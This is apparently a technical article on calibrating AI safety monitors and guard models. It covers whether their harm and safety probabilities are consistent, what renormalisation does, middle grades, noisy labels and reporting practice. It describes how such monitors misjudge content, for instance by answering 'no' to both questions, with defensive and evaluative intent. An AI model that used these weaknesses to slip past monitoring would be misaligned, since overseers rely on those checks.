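*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate calls to a model create separate contexts, so the rules of probability alone don't force the answers to agree. Its test replaces a claim with its complement and leaves the evidence unchanged. If the prompt gives a probability p for the claim, the test changes it to 1 − p. A monitor prompt that quotes another classifier's score for harm would need the same change when the question switches to safety.

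### A monitor with two calibration errors

Suppose the 800 transcripts that scored 0.30 for harm in the 10,000-transcript example all score 0.85 when the monitor is asked whether they are safe. Reviewers found 160 of the 800 harmful.

| Question | Answer | Implied probability of harm | Frequency of harm | Error for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this harmful?" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| "Is this safe?" | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

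A developer who asked the monitor about harm would report that it over-forecasts harm in this group, while one who asked about safety would report that it under-forecasts harm. Both would be right about the forecasts they collected, and recoding the data would not remove the difference.

The choice of question can also change what the application does. If a miss counts as three units of loss and a false alarm as one, the threshold for blocking is a 0.25 probability of harm. When the monitor is asked about harm, the application blocks all 800 transcripts, including 640 harmless ones, for a loss of 640 units. When the monitor is asked about safety, the application passes them all, including 160 harmful ones, for a loss of 480 units.

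The sum of the answers reveals an error even before anyone labels the transcripts. For a group of cases that all received the same two answers,

$$p_{\text{harm}} + p_{\text{safe}} - 1 = (p_{\text{harm}} - \bar{y}) + \bigl(p_{\text{safe}} - (1 - \bar{y})\bigr),$$

where *ȳ* is the frequency of harm. The answers here exceed one by 0.15, which is the over-forecast of harm (0.10) plus the over-forecast of safety (0.05). Whatever the reviewers had found, those two errors would have added up to 0.15, so at least one answer had to be wrong.

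Answers that sum to one can still be wrong. For this group, 0.60 for harm and 0.40 for safety would be consistent but badly wrong. A monitor can also be calibrated on each question and still contradict itself on single cases. Suppose it gave all 800 transcripts a 0.20 probability of harm, but gave half of them a 0.70 probability of safety and the other half 0.90, and all these probabilities matched the actual frequencies. The two answers would then sum to 0.90 for half of the transcripts and 1.10 for the rest.

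### What renormalising guarantees

Many guard models divide the probabilities of the two label words by their total, a step known as *renormalisation*, which makes them sum to one whatever the model computed. That sum doesn't show that a model satisfies the rule, because both probabilities come from a single question. If "yes" to "Is this harmful?" gets 0.30, then "no" gets 0.70 by arithmetic, which doesn't show how the model would answer "Is this safe?"

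Even if a monitor is asked only one question, its forecasts of harm and safety can be inconsistent without renormalisation, because the model also assigns some probability to words other than "Yes" and "No". Suppose it gives "Yes" 0.24, "No" 0.56 and everything else 0.20. Renormalising gives 0.30 and 0.70. An analyst who instead uses 0.24 for harm and 0.56 for safety has forecasts that sum to 0.80. For the 800 transcripts above, the forecast of harm would be 0.04 too high and the forecast of safety 0.24 too low, so calibration error would depend on which outcome is coded as the event.

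The software also has to find every form of the label. *Granite Guardian* (2024), a paper on a family of guard models, adds up the probabilities of all the likely first tokens that contain "yes" or "no", ignoring capitals and spaces. If 0.04 of the 0.24 above came from a lowercase "yes" and the software missed it, the renormalised probability of harm would be 0.26 instead of 0.30.

### An experiment with 480 pairs of questions

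*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested negation complementarity on two models. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is a *typed-decision model*, which answers a declared question with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight language model, and the researchers obtained its probabilities in two ways. The *first-token readout* takes the probabilities that the model's first word is "yes" or "no" and rescales them to sum to 1. The *stated* probabilities are numbers the model writes down for each answer.

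In 100 of the 160 items, the models had to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, they had to decide whether medical passages support a yes, no or inconclusive answer to a research question. None of the items was a safety judgement. For each of an item's three labels, the researchers asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and, in a separate request, "Is it true that the label is not X?", which produced 480 pairs of answers.

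| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance of the sum from one | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Mean sum minus one | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 from one | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev's answers leaned slightly towards "yes". Qwen's first-token readout leaned strongly towards "no", and in 196 of the 480 pairs it was "no" for both the statement and its negation. Qwen's stated probabilities leaned towards "yes", so at least part of the inconsistency comes from how researchers extract a probability rather than from the model's underlying judgement. The stated probabilities broke the rule less often than Jev's but by larger amounts. They were also very coarse, and 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95.

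A safety monitor that behaved like the first-token readout would often answer "no" to both "Is this harmful?" and "Is this safe?" about the same transcript. An application that blocks only what the monitor calls harmful would pass that transcript, while one that passes only what the monitor calls safe would block it.

Li and colleagues checked several other explanations for the difference between the models:

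- **Confidence.** Answers near 0 or 1 leave less room for disagreement. In the 253 pairs where both models gave similar probabilities to the positive statement, the mean violation was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's first-token readout.
- **Double negatives.** "Not contradiction" and "not negative" are confusing phrases. Without those two labels, the violations were 0.057 and 0.385.
- **Random variation.** The researchers asked Jev every question twice. Its answers varied enough to explain a violation of only 0.013.
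- **Probability on other words.** Keeping only the first-token readouts with at least 0.8 on "yes" and "no" changed the gap between the models from 0.229 to 0.228.

The study had no control for ordinary paraphrase, which matters more for Jev. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and for the equivalent "either Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its violation of 0.064, so Jev may be sensitive to wording in general and not to negation in particular. The results for Qwen come from one model with its reasoning mode switched off.

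Jev was also much more consistent when it was confident. Its mean violation was 0.142 when its answer to the positive statement was close to 0.5, but only 0.018 when it was close to 0 or 1. Qwen's first-token violation was still 0.272 for its most confident answers. In many of those pairs, it gave "the label is X" a probability near zero but "the label is not X" a probability well below one. This pattern would cause problems in a monitor because most traffic is plainly harmless. A request for a bread recipe might get 0.01 for "harmful" but only 0.60 for "safe", which implies a 0.40 probability of harm.

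### Do other models do better?

Earlier research also found inconsistency in language models. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models broke several rules of probability, although larger models came closer to satisfying them.

OpenAI's GPT-5 was almost perfectly consistent in an experiment reported in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). It answered questions that 553 Americans had answered before the 2020 presidential election, including how likely Donald Trump was to win a given state and how likely Joe Biden was to win it. The sum of GPT-5's two answers differed from one by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for the people's answers.

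This was an easier test than two separate calls to a monitor. Each question named a candidate and contained no negation. GPT-5's prompt also included its last seven answers. The six questions about single states came first, so its answer for one candidate was always in the prompt when it was asked about the other. The experiment shows that GPT-5 gives consistent numbers when its earlier answer is in the prompt.

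Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions such as whether "might" follows from "probably". Most leaned towards either "yes" or "no" regardless of the logic. Replacing a word like "incorrect" with "not correct" changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. Hasan and colleagues argue that these results conflict with the claim that GPT-5 is internally consistent, but they didn't test GPT-5.

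If a monitor is biased towards answering "yes", the direction of its calibration error depends on the question. Suppose the bias adds 0.05 to the probability of "yes" in an otherwise calibrated monitor. The monitor will overestimate the probability of harm by 0.05 if the prompt asks about harm, and underestimate it by 0.05 if the prompt asks about safety.

Some models ignore negation. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models ethical dilemmas with a proposed decision worded in several ways, including with "should" and "should not". Some models endorsed an action 80% to 97% of the time even when the proposal was not to take it. Small open-source models were about twice as unstable as commercial ones.

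Judges can be just as unresponsive when researchers reverse their instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for judging answers in health conversations but kept the answers the same. The judge should have reversed its verdict, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) kept the meaning of each grade and reversed only the numbers, so that a low number meant what a high one had meant before. This affected some judges much more than others, but it affected all of them to some degree. A score called "safety" and a score called "harm" may therefore differ even if both prompts describe the same scale.

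The choice of event can also matter when another model reads the probability. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) described risky decisions to seven models, giving either the chance of success (such as 80%) or the chance of not succeeding (20%). The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. GPT-5's recommendation changed in 33.4% of cases, so a model that gives consistent probabilities may still respond differently to two descriptions of the same risk.

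### How people compare

According to *support theory*, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. The theory predicts that the probabilities people give to an event and its complement sum to about one, while those they give to three or more exhaustive possibilities sum to more than one. Jev's answers resemble this pattern, since its probabilities for the three labels sum to 1.14 on average. Qwen's first-token probabilities sum to 0.71.

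Macchi, Osherson and Krantz reported in 1999 that people's probability judgements of complementary events could sum to less than one, which violates the two-outcome prediction. Williams and Mandel (2007), in *Do Evaluation Frames Improve the Quality of Conditional Probability Judgment?*, suspected that the wording of the questions was responsible. They showed 40 students records of patients with and without a virus and asked how likely an illness was to be present or absent. The two answers summed to 89 out of 100 on average when the question named only one outcome, and to 96 when it named both, as in "present rather than absent".

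The choice of words may contribute to inconsistent answers. In Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic's *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), the numbers people attach to "likely" and "unlikely" sum to 85 out of 100, compared with about 96 for the average of 19 language models. In early trials, models sometimes read the scale backwards, so the researchers stated in the prompt that a higher number means a more likely event.

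### What is known about safety questions

No published experiment seems to have asked one monitor both whether content is harmful and whether it is safe, then checked whether the two probabilities sum to 1. The closest is *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026), which asked seven models that read images and text to label inputs "U" for unsafe or "S" for safe, using 15 wordings of the same instruction. For a given input, the probability of "unsafe" had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the wordings, depending on the model and benchmark.

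Weng and colleagues renormalised over the two labels, so every prompt's probabilities summed to one, and no wording reversed the question. But the variation they found matters for testing complementarity on safety judgements, because with that much variation, two wordings of the same harm question would typically differ by about 0.2 to 0.4, comparable to the 0.293 for Qwen. Researchers who compared one harm question with one safety question couldn't tell whether the reversal or the wording caused the difference, so they would need several wordings of each.

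Text moderators are sensitive to wording too. Weng and colleagues found that paraphrasing the policy in Hu's benchmark changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points, although the models mostly kept leaning towards the same kind of error. A single word in the input can also have a large effect. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe, but gave the one-word prompt "unsafe" 18.2%. The word may plausibly also affect a model when it appears in the question, but their test doesn't show this.

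### Asking both ways

The obvious remedy is to ask both questions and average the two implied probabilities of harm:

$$p_{\text{average}} = \frac{p_{\text{harm}} + (1 - p_{\text{safe}})}{2}.$$

In the worked case, averaging the two implied probabilities of harm gives (0.30 + 0.15)/2 = 0.225, close to the true frequency of 0.20. If the monitor leans towards "yes" equally strongly on both questions, averaging removes the lean completely, because the lean raises one implied probability of harm and lowers the other by the same amount. Averaging does not correct a monitor that overestimates harm on both questions.

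The experiment by Li and colleagues allows a rough check. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the probabilities of the three labels should average 1/3. The table shows how far the averages were from 1/3 for the positive question alone and after combining it with the negated one.

| | Positive question alone | Both questions averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.047 | +0.020 |
| Qwen, first token | −0.095 | +0.037 |
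| Qwen, stated | +0.009 | −0.019 |

Averaging the positive and negated answers cuts the overall bias by more than half for Jev and for Qwen's first-token readout. It slightly increases the bias of the stated probabilities, because their positive answers were already about right and their negated ones were not. Overall bias is calculated across all items, so it doesn't show whether forecasts for individual items improve.

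The safety experiment by Weng and colleagues offers indirect support. The average over 15 wordings had a better logarithmic score than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and a lower event ECE in 10. Any three wordings typically gave about 60% of the improvement in the logarithmic score. But a single wording did better than the uncalibrated average when labelled data from the same benchmark were used to choose and recalibrate it. Its average ECE on new cases from that benchmark was 0.042, compared with 0.109 for the uncalibrated average. On a different benchmark, the recalibrated single wording had an ECE of 0.133, compared with 0.097 for a recalibrated average. A deployer whose labelled data closely resemble the traffic may therefore gain more from recalibrating one question than from asking several.

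Averaging also hides disagreement between the two answers. Suppose a monitor gives a 0.90 probability of harm and a 0.90 probability of safety. These answers contradict each other, since the second implies a 0.10 probability of harm, but averaging 0.90 and 0.10 gives 0.50. A monitor that answers 0.50 to both questions gets the same average, so the developer can only notice the contradiction by keeping both numbers.

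### Showing both probabilities

A developer could instead have the monitor give both probabilities in one reply. The two would then be consistent with each other, but not necessarily with the monitor's reply to the opposite question. Qwen gave a probability for "yes" and one for "no", which the researchers scaled to sum to one. Its "yes" probabilities for a question and its negation should also sum to one, but they missed by 0.122 on average. Naming both outcomes reduced the problem for the students in Williams and Mandel's experiment but didn't remove it.

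Displaying "20% harmful, 80% safe" keeps whoever acts on the score from responding to only one side. Zhang and colleagues found that putting the probability in a standard form reduced changes in the models' recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7% in a follow-up test. But if the software calculates the 80% by subtracting 20% from 100%, the display isn't evidence of how the monitor would answer a question about safety. A threshold or recalibration fitted to the harm question needs a new test before it is used for the safety question.

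## What if the outcome has several grades or uncertain labels?

When there is a grade between safe and unsafe, the two are no longer complements. Switching the event from unsafe to safe then changes what the monitor is predicting, which can change the calibration error. Wrong labels shift the observed frequencies and can make a calibrated monitor look miscalibrated.

### A guard model with a middle grade

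The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models that label text safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the deployer's policy. The developers had few examples of such content, so they used disagreement between models to identify it. They split their training data in two and trained a pair of models on each half, one inclined to answer "unsafe" and the other "safe". Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and the developers labelled a text controversial if the pair disagreed.

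Most public benchmarks have only two labels, so the developers merge the middle grade before scoring. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The largest model's F1 scores for English prompts, out of 100, depend heavily on the mode:

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
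| Average over all seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The published average of 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. With either mode fixed, the model's average falls slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a competing guard. The 90.0 isn't meaningless, because a deployer who knows their own policy can pick the right mode in advance, but the developers picked the modes after seeing the results.

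Aegis-Guard, one of the guards that Liu and colleagues tested, has the same choice built in. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), its Defensive version treats content that "needs caution" as unsafe, and its Permissive version treats it as safe. The two versions' probabilities of "unsafe" therefore refer to different events.

The Qwen developers also used their guard to train another model. One reward required the guard to label the response safe, and a second penalised unsafe responses. Because the guard has a third grade, controversial, each reward needs a rule for it. The developers state that a controversial response fails the first requirement, but not whether the second reward penalises it.

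### What merging can hide

Suppose a monitor's forecasts for 1,000 transcripts average 80% safe, 12% borderline and 8% unsafe. Reviewers find 800 safe, 170 borderline and 30 unsafe.

| Event | Average forecast | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Borderline | 0.12 | 0.17 | +0.05 |
| Unsafe | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Not safe (borderline or unsafe) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
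| Not unsafe (safe or borderline) | 0.92 | 0.97 | +0.05 |

"Safe" and "not safe" are complements, and so are "unsafe" and "not unsafe". Switching the event within either pair only changes the sign of the gap, as proved earlier. But "unsafe" and "safe" are not complements here, so switching from "unsafe" to "safe" can also change the gap's size, which falls from five points to zero.

A developer who merges borderline with unsafe would report that the monitor is calibrated on average. A deployer who sends unsafe transcripts to an emergency team would expect 80 of them but get 30. Confidence ECE wouldn't reveal this gap either. If every transcript received exactly these forecasts, the verdict would always be "safe" with a confidence of 0.80, and it would be right 80% of the time.

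*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) treats merging as one of several "lenses" for inspecting a model. If the frequencies match the whole set of forecast probabilities, they still match after any merger, because frequencies and probabilities add up in the same way. A match after merging doesn't guarantee a match before it, since errors inside a merged group can cancel.

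### Calibration class by class

A stricter check treats each grade in turn as the event and all the other grades together as its complement. A monitor is calibrated *class by class* if, for every grade *i* and every probability *s*,

$$P(Y = i \mid S_i = s) = s,$$

where *S_i* is the probability it gives to grade *i*. Silva Filho and colleagues define a matching error, classwise ECE, as the average of the event ECEs for the separate grades. If all 1,000 transcripts received the average forecast above, the three errors would be 0, 0.05 and 0.05, for a classwise ECE of 0.033. It is better to print the three errors than their average, which doesn't show that the forecasts of "safe" were right.

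With three grades, this check also covers merging the middle grade with either of the others, because each merger leaves one grade on its own. With four grades, a monitor could be calibrated for each grade and still be miscalibrated for "one of the two worst grades".

Even with three grades, errors can cancel between different forecasts. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a model with six equally common forecasts that passes the class-by-class check. Take their three classes to be safe, borderline and unsafe, in that order. Two of the forecasts are then

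- (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where the true frequencies are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and
- (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), where they are (0.7, 0.0, 0.3).

Both forecasts give "safe" a probability of 0.6, which is right when they are pooled, but each is off by 0.10 on its own. Detecting these errors requires a separate group for every combination of probabilities. If a monitor rounds to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible forecasts for two outcomes, 66 for three grades and 286 for four, so most groups in a real test set would be nearly empty.

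Checking only the most likely grade is a much weaker test than checking the full forecast. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, give the example of a model that grades tumours from 1 to 4. The forecasts (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) have the same top grade and the same confidence, so confidence ECE pools them. But the first gives a 20% chance of a grade 3 or 4 tumour and the second gives 40%, a difference that could greatly affect the choice of therapy.

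When there are only two outcomes, class-by-class calibration and full calibration are equivalent. Confidence calibration is not equivalent to them, as the earlier example with forecasts of 0.10 and 0.90 showed, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues both write that it is.

The names for these conditions aren't reliable either, and Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) complain of their "perplexing variety" in *Hierarchies of Calibration*. They use *marginal calibration* to mean that the average forecast matches the overall frequency of each class, while other authors use it for the stricter class-by-class condition. A monitor that gives every transcript a random forecast could meet the weaker condition if its average forecast matched those frequencies.

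### The ranked probability score

The class-by-class check ignores the order of the grades, and so does the Brier score when it is summed over classes. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) illustrates this with two forecasts for a case in the lowest class. In a safety version of the example, the transcript is safe and two monitors each give "safe" a probability of 1/4. One puts the remaining 3/4 on "borderline", and the other puts it on "unsafe". Both forecasts get the same Brier score and the same logarithmic score, though most deployers would consider the second forecast worse.

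The *ranked probability score*, which Epstein proposed in 1969, uses the order. It cuts the scale between each pair of neighbouring grades, calculates a Brier score at each cut-off and adds them up. For one case with *K* grades,

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(P_k - O_k)^2,$$

where *P_k* is the forecast probability of grade *k* or lower, and *O_k* is 1 if the true grade is *k* or lower and 0 otherwise. The first monitor above scores 0.75² + 0 = 0.56, and the second scores 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.13. With two grades there is only one cut-off, so the result is the ordinary Brier score. The score is also proper, as *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) notes.

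Suppose again that all 1,000 transcripts received the forecast (0.80, 0.12, 0.08). The Brier score is 0.1600 at the cut-off between safe and the rest, and 0.0316 at the cut-off between unsafe and the rest, for a ranked score of 0.1916. (Some authors divide by the number of cut-offs, as *PreAct-Bench* does when it compares models' ratings with people's, which would give 0.0958.)

Listing the grades from unsafe to safe instead doesn't change the score. It swaps the event and its complement at each cut-off, which leaves each Brier score the same, and the order of the cut-offs doesn't affect the sum of those scores.

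Any other reordering changes the score. Software that sorts labels alphabetically would list the grades as borderline, safe, unsafe. One cut-off would then separate borderline from safe and unsafe, and the ranked score would fall to 0.1752, making the monitor look better because of a sorting mistake.

Even a correct ranked score doesn't show which cut-off has the error. A monitor that forecast (0.85, 0.12, 0.03) for the same transcripts would also score 0.1916. Its forecast for "unsafe" would be correct, but it would forecast only 150 transcripts that are not safe, when there are 200. The score also depends mostly on the cut-off with the more uncertain outcome. Over-forecasting "unsafe" adds only 0.0025, although the original monitor forecast more than twice as many unsafe transcripts as there were.

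*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) suggests drawing a calibration plot for each cut-off, so three grades give two plots. For a safety monitor, the plots would cover the events "not safe" and "unsafe", which are probably the two a deployer most wants to act on.

### When the labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that the reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that 1% of 10,000 transcripts are truly harmful, and that reviewers mark 2% of the safe ones harmful and 10% of the harmful ones safe.

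| | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

In this example, 2.88% of transcripts are labelled harmful, but more than two thirds of those are safe. If the monitor's average forecast is a correct 1%, it will seem to under-forecast harm almost threefold. If safe outcomes are counted as the event instead, the same comparison is 99% against 97.1%, which few readers would worry about. The gap is 1.88 points either way. Only its relative size differs, as it does for any error at a low base rate.

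Label error also bends the reliability diagram. If the labellers' error rates don't depend on the score, a group whose true frequency of harm is *p* will have a labelled frequency of

$$0.02\,(1 - p) + 0.90\,p = 0.02 + 0.88\,p.$$

For a perfectly calibrated monitor, forecasts of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.90 would appear to have harm rates of 0.029, 0.284 and 0.812. The monitor would seem to under-forecast harm below 1/6 and over-forecast it above 1/6, so its forecasts would look too extreme.

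The monitor in the 10,000-transcript example has this pattern, with observed frequencies of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.70. If reviewers had marked 1.2% of safe transcripts as harmful and 22% of harmful ones as safe, a perfectly calibrated monitor would have shown frequencies of 0.02, 0.24 and 0.70. Labeling errors could therefore explain most of the monitor's apparent miscalibration.

Real safety labels can be at least this unreliable. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled WildGuardMix prompts and agreed with the original label on 72.5% of them. They changed 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These changes almost cancel, raising the share of harmful prompts by only 2.9 points, so they would barely affect a check of the monitor's average forecast.

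Some disagreements arise because the labels record a different event, not because of a mistake. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), researchers collected seven models' responses to 6,000 prompts. Although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, only 3.7% of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs were harmful, mostly because the models answered malicious prompts safely. A monitor that correctly forecast harmful responses would look badly calibrated if it were scored against the prompt labels.

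### What a correction can do

Hanada and Futami study how to measure calibration with unreliable labels. If *a* is the probability that a labeller marks a safe case harmful, and *b* the probability that they mark a harmful case harmful, their method replaces each label *A* (1 or 0) with

$$U = \frac{A - a}{b - a}.$$

With the error rates above, a "harmful" label becomes 1.114 and a "safe" label becomes −0.023. Neither value is a possible outcome for a single transcript, but 288 of the first and 9,712 of the second add up to 100, the true number of harmful transcripts. The analyst then computes event ECE with the corrected labels. Swapping the event turns *a* into 1 − *b* and *b* into 1 − *a*, so each corrected label becomes one minus its old value and event ECE stays the same.

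When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed rate of labelling mistakes can change the corrected estimate a lot. An analyst who believed that labellers mark 2.5% of safe transcripts harmful, instead of 2%, would estimate a base rate of 0.43% instead of 1%, and one who believed the figure was 3% would get a negative estimate.

Labelling more transcripts doesn't remove the bias, but taking a majority vote among several labellers sometimes can. If three labellers err independently, the estimated frequency of harm after a vote would be 1.09%. If all three misread the same transcripts, the estimate would still be 2.88%.

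Analysts rarely know the error rates, but Hanada and Futami show how to estimate them from several people's labels for the same cases. Three labellers are enough, or two if the analyst can split the cases by score into groups with different shares of harm. The method assumes that labellers err independently among cases with the same true outcome and score. It also needs an assumption from outside the data, such as that one labeller is more likely to mark a case harmful when it is harmful than when it is safe. Without one, the analyst can't tell whether labellers are usually right or usually wrong, because both would produce the same labels if the true outcomes were reversed.

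One experiment tested three recalibration methods on each of four datasets with simulated labelling errors. Fitting to the raw labels raised the true calibration error in 11 of the 12 combinations, while fitting to the corrected labels lowered it in 11. On one dataset, the error was 6.6% before recalibration, and logistic calibration raised it to 12.3% with raw labels but lowered it to 2.4% with corrected ones.

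They also used photographs that real people had sorted into animals and vehicles. Recalibrating to the raw answers cut the error measured against those answers from 2.8% to 0.5%, but raised the error measured against the reference labels. A developer without reference labels would have seen only the improvement.

The correction handles only two outcomes, so it can't yet be used with a middle grade. It also assumes that, among cases with the same true label, the rate of labeling errors doesn't vary with the score, which is doubtful for safety labels. In *Paved with True Intents*, annotators moved 18.7% of adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of other prompts. If adversarial prompts also tend to get middling scores, the errors will be concentrated at those scores. The correction also assumes that each case has one true label, so if one policy allows the content and another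 forbids it, the deployer has to choose a policy first.

Rechecking labels by hand avoids these assumptions, but the result depends on which cases are rechecked. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 cases in which a guard had apparently failed a benchmark, and concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 731 and the guard in 648. The other 41 were controversial. Reviewing only apparent failures misses labels that wrongly count in the guard's favour, such as when both the guard and the benchmark call a harmful prompt safe. A random sample from each range of scores would catch these errors as well as those that count against the guard.

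## What should a report state, and how can a reader check it?

A calibration report should state in words which outcome counts as the event, keep that choice fixed throughout, and include enough counts for a reader to recompute the results with the other outcome as the event. For a safety monitor, the event should normally be harm. A reader who has the scores and outcomes can then make safety the event instead and check that each number changes, or stays the same, as it should.

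### What to print

1. Name the event on every axis and beside every score, because "miss", "precision" and "over-forecast" all change meaning with it.
2. Give the monitor's exact question and explain how the software turned its answer into a probability. A monitor asked about safety may not give one minus its answer about harm.
3. Give the number of harmful and safe test cases and the base rate expected in use, because a monitor calibrated at one base rate will generally be miscalibrated at another.
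4. Say what the labels record and who assigned them, since a label for a harmful prompt isn't a label for a harmful response.
5. Plot the probability of harm from 0 to 1 without folding it at one half, so that the direction of each error stays visible.
6. Print the number of cases at each point and add a second panel for forecasts from 0 to 0.1, where most traffic lies.
7. Give the signed bias, which is the average forecast minus the base rate, because ECE and the Brier score have no sign.
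8. Split the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, since the total doesn't separate poor calibration from poor discrimination.
9. Report calibration separately for flagged and passed cases (top-label calibration), because the passed cases dominate any average.
10. State the number of bins, their edges, which edge belongs to which bin and what happens to ties, because each of these can change event ECE. CORP avoids most of these choices.
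11. Mark the thresholds in use on the plot, because errors near them are the ones that change decisions.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) show why the sign of the bias matters with an example in *Calibration*. Two models of heart disease risk ranked 2 million British patients almost equally well, with ROC areas of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated model would have selected 110.

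The last item follows from Flores and colleagues' point that a score used with one fixed threshold only has to put cases on the correct side of that threshold. In the 10,000-transcript example with a threshold of 0.09, each forecast is on the same side of the threshold as its frequency, so the miscalibration changes no decision. With a threshold of 0.25, the application wrongly blocks the middle group.

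### Which event should be the default?

Harm coding suits most monitors because harm is usually the rare outcome, and under safe coding even a doubled risk can look like a rounding difference. The deployer's application also acts on the probability of harm, blocking a transcript or sending it to a reviewer when that probability is high enough. Readers from weather forecasting or medicine will expect the event to be what people want to be warned about, such as a tornado or a tumour.

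Counting the safe outcome as the event is reasonable when the claim is about safety. People who verify machines, such as Mao and colleagues, often forecast safety, and recoding their results to count the unsafe outcome instead would make them harder to compare with other work in that field. A deployer may also want to claim that what the monitor passes is safe.

When harm is rare, most passed transcripts would be safe even without a monitor, so reporting only the percentage that are safe can overstate the monitor's benefit. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful and the example monitor flags only scores above 0.5. By the prior-shift formula, 99.3% of the transcripts it passes would be safe, compared with 99.0% without any monitor. The deployer can make the benefit easier to judge by reporting that about 71 of every 10,000 passed transcripts would be harmful, compared with 100 if everything were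 passed.

Authors should report results under both codings when they use F1 or another asymmetric score and expect readers from both traditions. They should also do this when the monitor answered separate questions about harm and safety, because the two sets of forecasts need separate plots. If there is a middle grade between safe and unsafe, the two events to report are "unsafe" and "not safe". For a single set of forecasts, there is no reason to give the Brier score twice, because it is the same under both codings and a reader might mistake the repeated number for two separate successes.

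### A model report

The report below is for the 10,000-transcript example. The question, the labelling procedure and the expected base rate are invented, like the data.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The transcript is harmful under the deployer's policy (harmful = 1, safe = 0) |
| Question | "Is this transcript harmful? Answer yes or no." |
| Readout | Probability of "yes" divided by the total for "yes" and "no" |
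| Labels | Two reviewers per transcript, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Test set | 480 harmful and 9,520 safe transcripts, a base rate of 4.8% |
| Base rate expected in use | 1% |
| Binning | None; one group for each distinct score |
| Signed bias | +0.003 (average forecast 0.051, base rate 0.048) |
| Event ECE | 0.021 |
| Brier score | 0.0363 = 0.0017 (reliability) − 0.0111 (resolution) + 0.0457 (uncertainty) |
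| Passed at a threshold of 0.5 | 9,800 transcripts; 3.4% harmful forecast, 3.5% observed; event ECE 0.017 |
| Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 200 transcripts; 90% harmful forecast, 70% observed; event ECE 0.200 |
| Result in words | Under-forecasts harm at 0.01; over-forecasts it at 0.30 and 0.90 |

A table can replace the diagram here because there are only three points. The site *Forecast verification* notes that some users find such a table easier to understand.

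| Forecast of harm | Transcripts | Harmful | Observed frequency (95% interval) | Forecast minus frequency | Frequency expected at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 180 | 2.0% (1.7% to 2.3%) | −0.01 | 0.4% |
| 0.30 | 800 | 160 | 20.0% (17.4% to 22.9%) | +0.10 | 4.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 140 | 70.0% (63.3% to 75.9%) | +0.20 | 32% |

The signed bias isn't enough on its own, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. For the passed transcripts, the average forecast is almost exactly right only because under-forecasting at 0.01 offsets over-forecasting at 0.30. The last column shows that, at the base rate expected in use, the monitor would over-forecast harm in every group, including the lowest.

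### The swap test

The test needs only the list of forecasts and outcomes.

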